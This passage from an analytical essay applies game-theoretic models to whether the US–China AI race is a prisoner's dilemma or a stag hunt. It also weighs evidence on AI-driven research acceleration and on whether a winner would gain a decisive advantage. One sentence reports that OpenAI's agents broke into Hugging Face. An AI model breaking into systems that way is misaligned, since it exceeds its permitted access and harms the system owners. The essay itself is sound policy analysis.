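where *a* and *b* are what each would spend if the other did not exist, and *k* is how strongly they react. Suppose that A is observed spending 100 and B 80. Those figures fit a race in which *a* is 60, *b* is 30 and *k* is 0.5. They fit equally well if *a* is 100, *b* is 80 and neither country reacts to the other. Now suppose that A's own motives weaken by 30, perhaps because investors lose interest or voters turn against data centres.

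| | Spending now | After A's own motives weaken by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Each reacts to the other** | A 100, B 80 | A 60, B 60 |
| **Neither reacts** | A 100, B 80 | A 70, B 80 |

When country A cuts its spending, country B cuts its own if the two are racing, but carries on as before if they are in ordinary competition. We therefore can't tell which situation the United States and China are in from the totals people usually quote, for investment or data centres. We can tell only from how each country responds to changes in the other's spending.

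Rendall and colleagues in effect argue that China's *k* is low for superintelligence and that American behaviour could raise it. Their argument would be weaker if the Chinese government took chips away from profitable uses and gave them to one or two laboratories for training, if leading companies stopped publishing their models on official orders, or if officials set a target date for AGI. The strongest evidence against it would be a jump in state spending, or a cut in safety testing, soon after an American breakthrough and with no commercial reason. Equivalent evidence on the American side would be federal control of the laboratories, or an end to H200 sales because of something China had built.

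If Congress forced a pause in American AI development for domestic reasons, observers could see how Chinese development responded. If the two countries are reacting to each other, Chinese efforts would ease too. But Chinese development might also slow only because Chinese companies had fewer new American models to distil, so observers would need to check whether the Chinese government had changed its own plans. If China kept the same pace, it could still have been racing, because a state that badly wanted to win might see a rival's pause as its best chance.

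## Whether the incentives form a prisoner's dilemma

Whether a rival would exploit a pause depends on how much it could gain by racing alone. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt above differ on that point, but their numbers were only illustrations. Since 2013, researchers have built models that calculate the payoffs from quantities such as the value of winning, the speed a state gains by cutting corners and the harm a disaster would do. In most of these models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small compared with the advantage of winning, and a stag hunt when it is large.

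### Speed against safety

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

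Suppose neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. Both teams keep lowering their safety until the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, each settles on a safety level of 0.5. Half of all such races end in disaster, although each team would have had the same chance of winning if both had been fully careful.

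Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two bitter rivals, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two bitter rivals, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
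| **Five bitter rivals, *μ* = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A high *μ* means that capability matters more than cutting corners, so races are safer in the second row than in the first. Surprisingly, ignorance is safest in every row. A team with a capability of 1.5 and one bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.75 if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that its rival has 1.4, it drops to 0.1 and accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster, because any more caution would tempt the rival to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". The third row shows that milder rivals can still be safer when all capabilities are known than when each team knows only its own.

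The model assumes that no team can stay out of the race and that a disaster is never worse than a bitter rival's victory. These assumptions may make racing look more natural than it is. The second excludes the main reason people give for stopping, which is that a disaster would be worse than losing.

### When luck decides

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, made room for luck. If *d* is a state's lead in score, its chance of winning is

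1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 62 percent if *m* is 5 and 88 percent if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, a state that cuts corners buys very little with the extra risk, so it has less reason to do so.

Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, two states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than two that know only their own when *m* is below about 6, and more risk when it is above. Openness can lower risk because a state that learns it has no hope of catching up stops gambling, but it can also raise risk because two states that learn they are level both gamble heavily.

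They read the missile gap this way. Khrushchev hoped his boasts would persuade Americans that they had already lost. He offered no proof, and the Americans, who believed they were behind but could not be sure by how much, built faster. Sputnik was the reverse case, a public demonstration by a close rival, and it made Eisenhower speed up a satellite project he had let drift. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, and Sputnik increased haste more than danger.

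A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and funding and secrecy followed. If AI develops in the same way, rivals would benefit from being open about their capabilities early on but would have reason to regret openness later. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought AI was still at the early stage because experts then expected human-level systems to be decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AGI within a decade.

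### RAND's threshold

Aschenbrenner and many others say that the race is a prisoner's dilemma whatever the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out the conditions under which it is one. In the report's model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

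Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. One country can then expect:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 6 | 4.4 − *c* |
| **It races** | 7.6 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

Against a rival that restrains, racing adds 1.6 to the expected prize and costs *c*. So a country is tempted to cheat only when *c* is below 1.6. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

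and otherwise a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If *c* is 1, racing alone is worth 6.6, which beats the 6 from mutual restraint, and both countries end up with 5. If *c* is 3, racing alone is worth only 4.6, and neither has a reason to cheat on a rival it trusts.

In the right-hand column, where the rival races, racing is worth 1.6 more than restraint in this model, however large *c* is, because the rival's haste has already exposed both countries to the danger. A higher *c* does lower the trust that restraint requires. With these numbers, a country should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 1.6/*c*, which is 53 percent when *c* is 3 and 10 percent when *c* is 16.

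*c* is only the extra danger that comes from hurrying, not the total danger of AGI. Suppose a government thinks that careful development would do expected harm worth 5 and hasty development harm worth 6. It believes AGI is extremely dangerous, but its *c* is only 1, so it is still in a prisoner's dilemma. To leave the dilemma, it would have to believe that going slower substantially reduces the harm.

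### A prize that comes only once

Countries often revise their AI policies, and repeated play usually helps cooperation because a country that cheats has to face its rival again. Abraham and colleagues therefore built a repeated version of the game. In each round, AGI arrives with probability *r*. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect ordinary returns from AI and choose again. If it does, one of them wins the prize and the game ends.

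With *c* still at 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round without AGI a country earns 2 if both restrain, 1.9 if it races alone and 1.8 if both race. If neither country can react to the other, then by their formulas mutual restraint is stable only while *r* is below one in seven. Above that, the better chance of winning the prize outweighs the slightly lower returns in the rounds without AGI. If each country can respond to cheating by racing from the next round onwards, restraint is stable until *r* reaches two in three.

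Retaliation helps a great deal here, but it helps less as AGI gets closer and *r* rises, because once a state wins the one-time prize, there is no later round in which to retaliate.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play. His one-off game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, and adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when he added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The two RAND publications, published within a year or so of each other, disagree about repeated play but agree that shared danger can change the game.

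More danger does not always make an agreement easier to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month pause in which the leader deters cheating by threatening to restart its own programme. In one scenario, cooperating through the pause carries a 2.3 percent risk and racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk. Racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. At the model's standard cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

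If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat to join it is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth less. The agreement then lasts 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. All these dates depend on assumed numbers and should not be used for planning. The more important point, which advocates of a pause rarely mention, is that a government that thinks a race would be suicidal can't easily threaten to join one.

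### Four worlds

The 2013 model treated disaster as no worse than defeat. Edward Roussel and six co-authors dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both sides lose *C*, which can be any size. A state either pauses (*s* = 1) or races (*s* = 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins). Luck enters the model as technological uncertainty, *σ*, which is the inverse of Emery-Xu's *m*.

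Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice, and let *b* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the boost from racing. Against a rival that pauses, the state should pause too if *C* is at least

*W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × *L* − 1

and against a rival that races it should still pause if *C* is at least

*sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*b*) − 1) × *L* − 1

Suppose the two states are bitter rivals and the technology is fairly predictable, so that *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. Then *b* is 1.5. If the states are level, *L* is 0.5 and the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If only one state raced, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 82 percent, which explains why fairly mild concern about catastrophe would not stop it.

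If one state is ahead by 0.3, it wins 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice. Both of its thresholds fall below zero, so it pauses however little it minds a catastrophe. Even if it pauses while the laggard races, it still has an 82 percent chance of winning. When the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance from about 5 percent to 18 percent, and the laggard races as long as *C* is below about 3.9.

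| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | States are level | One state is ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| **2** | Each pauses if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| **4** | Each pauses if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to | Both pause |
| **9** | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues name these outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust, Subversion (only the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The percentages follow from their payoffs. Anything that makes speed less useful widens the range of conditions under which at least one state may pause. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

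Subversion resembles what American hawks expect China to do if the United States slows down. It happens only if losing is a disaster in itself for the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technologies, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader.

This is also the only model here in which a worried state may stop even if its rival won't. In the RAND model, a country that holds back alone does not make the world any safer. In Roussel's, it makes the world a little safer, because the careful state sometimes wins. When the two states are level, stopping alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. That reduction is worth near-certain defeat only if the state considers catastrophe at least about nine times as bad as winning is good.

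That result relies on an unusual meaning of "pause". A state that pauses in this model still develops superintelligence, but with perfect safety, and may still get there first. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe victory. Real proposals for a moratorium offer no state a victory, so fear of catastrophe would have to be the only reason to accept one.

### The simplest crossover

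*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the forum post from August 2026 that answers Hunter Ash, treats a pause as no one building anything. Winning gains *W*, losing costs the same amount, and catastrophe costs both sides *D*. If *P* is the chance that whoever wins loses control, a state that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD*, and mutual pausing is worth 0. Building alone is therefore the better choice only if *P* is below

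*W*/(*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50 percent. This is roughly Ash's threshold, since he said that restraint makes no sense unless the risk is "well north of 50%". If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Ash's figure therefore holds only if losing human control over the future is no worse than a geopolitical victory is good. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

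The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose. The post correctly concludes that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear does raise how confident a state must be that its rival will pause. Suppose the payoff is 1 for winning and −9 for catastrophe, and *P* is 20 percent, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the payoff for losing is −1, a state should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If the payoff for losing is −9, as it might be for a government that expects a victorious rival to destroy it, the threshold is 80 percent. Ash was wrong about the type of game but may still be right that two frightened governments would never trust each other enough to pause.

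### What the models assume

Nobody has measured any of these payoffs. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent risk from racing on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of control. The median estimate for human extinction in the same surveys was about 5 percent. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15, the two thresholds for level states move from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.9 and 5.2. The change is modest, but a government that considers catastrophe six times as bad as victory is good would pause at 5 percent and need some trust at 15.

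A deeper problem is that the model ties speed to risk one for one, so it cannot describe a government that thinks it can race safely. Many people who want to race believe this is possible. The RAND model can describe such a government, because *c* and *x* are separate numbers there, but it offers no way to estimate either. The size of *A* − *B* depends on the winner's advantage, on which there is at least some evidence.

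Most of the models have two players. That is reasonable for governments, since the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, but several American companies are also racing one another. In the 2013 model, with no information and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 60 percent when the number of bitter rivals goes from two to five. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to ensure that they do.

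The models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of payoffs. Roussel and the other authors acknowledge that a governing party has incentives of its own because it faces an election every few years. If a president gives a catastrophe only half its full weight because it would probably happen after they leave office, the crossover in the forum post's example rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. A reader of the post suggested that a leader might also privately value superintelligence as a way to avoid dying of old age, which would raise *W* for the person deciding, regardless of its value to the country.

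Finally, the models usually assume that the race ends when somebody wins and that only the winner's carelessness matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the loser's tests cause a disaster too. Both sides then spent less on safety, since each had less control over the outcome. The forum post's author, replying to a reader, argued that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause catastrophe, neither side wants to build at all when the risk is high. The two conclusions seem opposed because the forum post lets states stay out of the race and Emery-Xu's model doesn't. If a careless loser can still cause a disaster, a race becomes more dangerous and staying out of it more attractive.

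### When one side thinks the danger small

Cooperation in these models depends most on the assumption that both governments see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and list differing perceptions among the things a better model would include. Their table shows what would happen if perceptions differed.

Suppose a worried country believes that *c* is 3 and a sceptical one believes that it is 1. The sceptical country is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried country is in a stag hunt and would restrain itself if its rival did, but because its rival races, its best reply is to race too. One country's scepticism is therefore enough to make both race, and the worried country gets, by its own estimate, 3 instead of the 6 that mutual restraint would have given it.

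Two countries can race even if neither is a sceptic. Suppose both believe that *c* is 3, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other believes it is 1. A country that believed *c* was 1 would certainly race, so each country sees at most a 50 percent chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back makes sense only if that chance is at least 53 percent, so both race, although they agree about the danger and would both prefer to stop. If *c* were 4, a 40 percent chance would be enough, and both could hold back despite the same doubt. Worried governments therefore have a reason to show their concern in ways that a sceptic would not copy, as in Kydd's costly signalling.

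Roussel's model gives a worse result when the worried state is very worried. If two states are level and one puts *C* at 1 while the other puts it at 10, the worried one pauses and the sceptic races. Pausing mostly leaves the decision to the sceptic, which wins 82 percent of the time, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe when it does.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that states differ in how much they mind a disaster, not in how likely they think it is. A state that minds less cuts corners on safety, and its more careful rival responds by cutting some too. They suggest that democracies would probably mind more. That is a poor guide after September 2026, when the American president dismissed the safety fears as a hoax and a Chinese spokesman spoke of AI "getting out of control". Neither remark proves what a government would do, but they give little reason to think that only Beijing could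 be sceptical of the dangers.

Scepticism about superintelligence as a whole is much less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have seen something like it. A government that dismisses it sees a small *c* but also a small prize. If it thinks *A* is 3 and *B* is 2, it gains only 0.2 by racing alone, and even a slight shared risk would outweigh that. The greater danger is a government that believes in the prize but doubts the risk. Current advocates of an American sprint tend to fit that description, while Chinese officials who expect to catch up later mostly don't.

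*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that beliefs are shifting in favour of restraint. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; that year's summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk; and the national safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025 and has since rejected a slowdown. In the model, restraint depends on decision-makers in both capitals believing that a catastrophe would do great harm, and the opinions of researchers and voters affect those beliefs only indirectly.

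Evidence about danger would do more, especially if both governments could examine it. In the 2013 model, two close rivals who learn each other's capabilities may cut corners. If both instead learn that haste is dangerous, they move towards a stag hunt. They would therefore gain most by exchanging reports of accidents and failed safeguards without revealing who is ahead. That is hard to do, because reports of danger can also reveal capabilities. OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face was a warning to every government that read it, but it also showed how capable the agents were.

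## Whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage

In every model of the race, researchers had to assume the size of the prize for winning. This matters because a state that can recover from second place has little reason to rush.

Aschenbrenner and others think that AI will speed up AI research, that this will turn a lead of months into one no rival can close, and that the leader will then be able to dominate everyone else by force. By late 2026 there was good evidence for the first claim, but much less for the other two.

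### How a small lead could grow

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve their successors. A system that can do some of a research engineer's work helps to build a better one, which can do more. Once AI matched a good human researcher, a company with enough chips could run millions of copies. Rendall and colleagues describe similar feedback in hardware, where AI could design better chips and help factories make more of them. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

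Feedback does not automatically widen a lead. Suppose a follower goes through the same steps as the leader, six months later. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. The ratio grows only if the doublings speed up. In the table below, both countries start at 1, the first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
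|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 times |

The follower is still only six months behind. If progress slows for lack of chips, electricity or ideas, the follower catches up. A leader that wants lasting dominance therefore has about six months to do something its rival cannot undo. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues object that even the most brilliant ideas must first go through procurement and production, and in this example that would have to happen within the same six months.

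### The evidence from late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its old one.

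Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that its estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

In November, OpenAI published a different measure, log-perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. This may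 differ from METR's finding partly because OpenAI's score covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI expects AI's contribution to grow. It thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in that first stage is conceivable as soon as 2027, because its models made a similar leap in mathematics.

AI still does some kinds of research much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. METR has also tested AI's judgement, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot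 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI's performance on real research lags well behind the benchmark trends, and that the gap is growing.

These limits are a reason to doubt that a runaway explosion has begun, but they do not cancel the speed-up METR measured while AI was mostly assisting human researchers. METR also expected no major bottleneck to stop progress in the next 12 months, though with little confidence.

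Each of these figures compares a company with its own past, so none of them measures a lead over a rival. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind an American one. If only the American company doubles its pace, it makes 24 months' worth of progress in a year, measured at the old speed, while its rival makes 12. The gap grows from three months' worth to 15. If both companies double their pace, the gap stays at three months' worth, but the follower can cover it in six weeks instead of three months. METR's and OpenAI's measurements cover only American companies, so they cannot show which case applies to the United States and China.

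Anthropic's behaviour gives some indirect evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions on the grounds that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If McCandlish is right, secrecy protects part of the lead, and a spy or a departing employee could give that part away. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* adds that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased, so rivals could not buy access to them.

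### Fearon on mutual nuclear vulnerability

Even a state with a very large lead in AI would face rivals with nuclear weapons. In a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would do little to change this. In his view, nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

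To escape from this, a state would need AGI that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly every one that the rival used. Fearon works through how a believer might argue for this and how a rival could respond:

1. AGI breaks into the computer systems that control the rival's nuclear weapons. The rival can cut those systems off from outside networks, which engineers call air-gapping.
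2. AGI gets round the air gap by blackmailing or brainwashing the people who run the systems, or even the country's leaders. Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would even be among the five biggest problems in such a world.
3. AGI invents a perfect missile defence. The rival can smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory, perhaps along with illegal drugs, which already get through despite great efforts to stop them.
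4. AGI detects every smuggler. "That would really be something," Fearon replies.

Anyone who can keep assuming new powers for AGI will eventually be able to argue successfully that whoever wins the race would gain a decisive advantage. But Fearon points out that racing for such powers would then make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

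He therefore asks what AGI could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, for example by travelling faster than light, or predict a truly random choice. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes of attack, no amount of intelligence could reveal the choice before the order goes out. Submarine commanders could choose their patrol routes in a similar way. AGI also could not precisely predict events that depend on a huge number of interacting parts and on information nobody has. A surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force is such an event, and no state can rehearse it under real conditions.

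Fearon's last limit is the time the leader itself would need to put its advances to use. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would have to build factories, train soldiers and make thousands of small decisions, often while disagreeing about them. The half-year window in the earlier example therefore looks very short.

### Finding every hidden weapon

An attacker would need to be nearly perfect to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden weapons, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. It would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. If its chance against each weapon were 99.9 percent, it would destroy all of them about 90 percent of the time, which still leaves a one in ten risk of nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have no realistic way to find out beforehand whether its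 chance against each weapon was 99 percent or 99.9 percent.

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines the search for hidden weapons. An attacker has to combine reports from satellites, radar, underwater microphones and other sources and work out which ones refer to the same object, a task called sensor fusion. The number of possible matches grows extremely fast with the number of objects. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. If the defender adds ten decoys, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. By Fearon's account, Geist argues that finding every weapon may therefore be computationally intractable however good the computer is, and that defenders can make it harder still with decoys and AI-assisted deception.

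The search may still not be hopeless, because computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, and most of those trillions of matches would be absurd, such as pairing a submarine in the Pacific with a truck in Siberia. But an approximate answer helps an attacker much less when each weapon it misses could destroy a city.

States can also hide or deliver weapons in new ways. Fear of American missile defences seems to have been one reason Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. The political scientist Andrew Lim suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively.

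Fearon's case is weakest on timing. Submarines and mobile launchers take years to build, while the leader's advantage in the table grows from twofold to nearly ninefold in about five months. His argument therefore covers only states that have already arranged their forces to survive an attack. A country with a few missiles in known locations would be much more exposed, and even a well-prepared one would have to keep improving its forces before the leader's breakthrough.

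### Advantages that Fearon's argument does not rule out

Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that a superintelligence might do things nobody can now foresee. Experts have been wrong about such limits before. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fearon's doubts about missile defence and smuggling are engineering judgements that could also turn out wrong. His point about random choices is safer, because it concerns information that does not yet exist.

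So no government can rule out a decisive advantage for the winner. But the same uncertainty applies to what a superintelligence could do to its makers.

A leader might also gain an economic or political advantage. Fearon replies that the size of a rival's economy no longer decides whether it can conquer a nuclear state. That is a good answer about conquest, but a state can lose a great deal without being conquered. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, and nobody had invaded it. It had already lost its allies in Eastern Europe, and its economic failure was an important reason. A country that fell far behind in AI might similarly keep its territory but lose much of its influence.

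Advocates of AGI also expect it to provide tools that could manipulate a rival's political system, according to Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AGI could make most of a population believe whatever the AGI's owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to produce more division and distrust, which could hurt a country badly without putting its rival in charge.

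AI could also bring more limited military gains. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might take or hold territory that its rival did not consider vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He adds that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But in general he expects AI to help defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where improved sensors and weapons can find them.

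### Copying the leader and adopting what it built

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, and questioned whether winning would let a state dominate the losers completely. One reason for doubt is that others might quickly copy the winner. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

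The early nuclear age gives some reason to doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design, built with the help of spies. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on much of Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that the United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948 and that superintelligence would be far more useful. But even a state with extraordinary weapons cannot control events unless it has enough of them and is willing to use them.

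AI is easier to copy than a bomb in some respects. A stolen model is a set of files that works as well for the thief as for the company that trained it. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, requires access to those answers but not theft. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, its rivals can build on it instead of starting from scratch.

However, copying a rival's models does not give a country more compute. If two countries have the same automated researcher, but one has enough chips to run ten million copies and the other only one million, the first will probably still make discoveries faster. A leading company could also keep its best models internal, as Anthropic did with the models that sped up its research. Copying is therefore most likely to shorten a lead while companies still sell or publish their best models. It would do less in a secret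 race between governments, where espionage might be the only way to copy.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much it matters to invent a technology first. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity bring power mainly to the countries that spread them most widely through their economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in important areas of chemistry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy, largely because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and had a broad supply of mechanical engineers to make them work. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers.

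New technologies usually take a long time to spread. American power companies were selling electricity by the early 1880s, but it took until around 1920 for electric motors to supply about half of factories' mechanical power. If AI spreads at anything like that pace, a three-month lead at the frontier hardly matters. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect to make better use of it.

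The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AGI is that AGI could help with its own adoption. A shortage of engineers slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, and AGI could supply as many engineers as a country had the chips to run. It could not so easily rewrite laws, retrain managers or build power stations, but it might cut adoption time from decades to years. An early lead would then matter more than it did for electricity, although a follower could speed up adoption in the same way as soon as it had a similar model.

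### How each kind of advantage changes the incentive to race

A gradual economic advantage from wide adoption is the best-supported possibility, because several earlier technologies produced one and it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Countries would gain it by training workers, building power supplies and making AI reliable enough for hospitals and banks to trust. A country pursuing it would have little reason to skip safety tests to reach AGI a few months early, since a serious accident could slow adoption for years.

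A limited military advantage is also likely, especially in cyber operations and targeting. It gives governments a good reason to keep up, protect their networks and make their nuclear forces harder to find. But a state gets most of this advantage from equipping and training its forces, so it could reach AGI second and still be stronger in a particular conflict. The pressure to keep up is greatest where one quick operation could decide the outcome, as a Chinese attack on Taiwan might.

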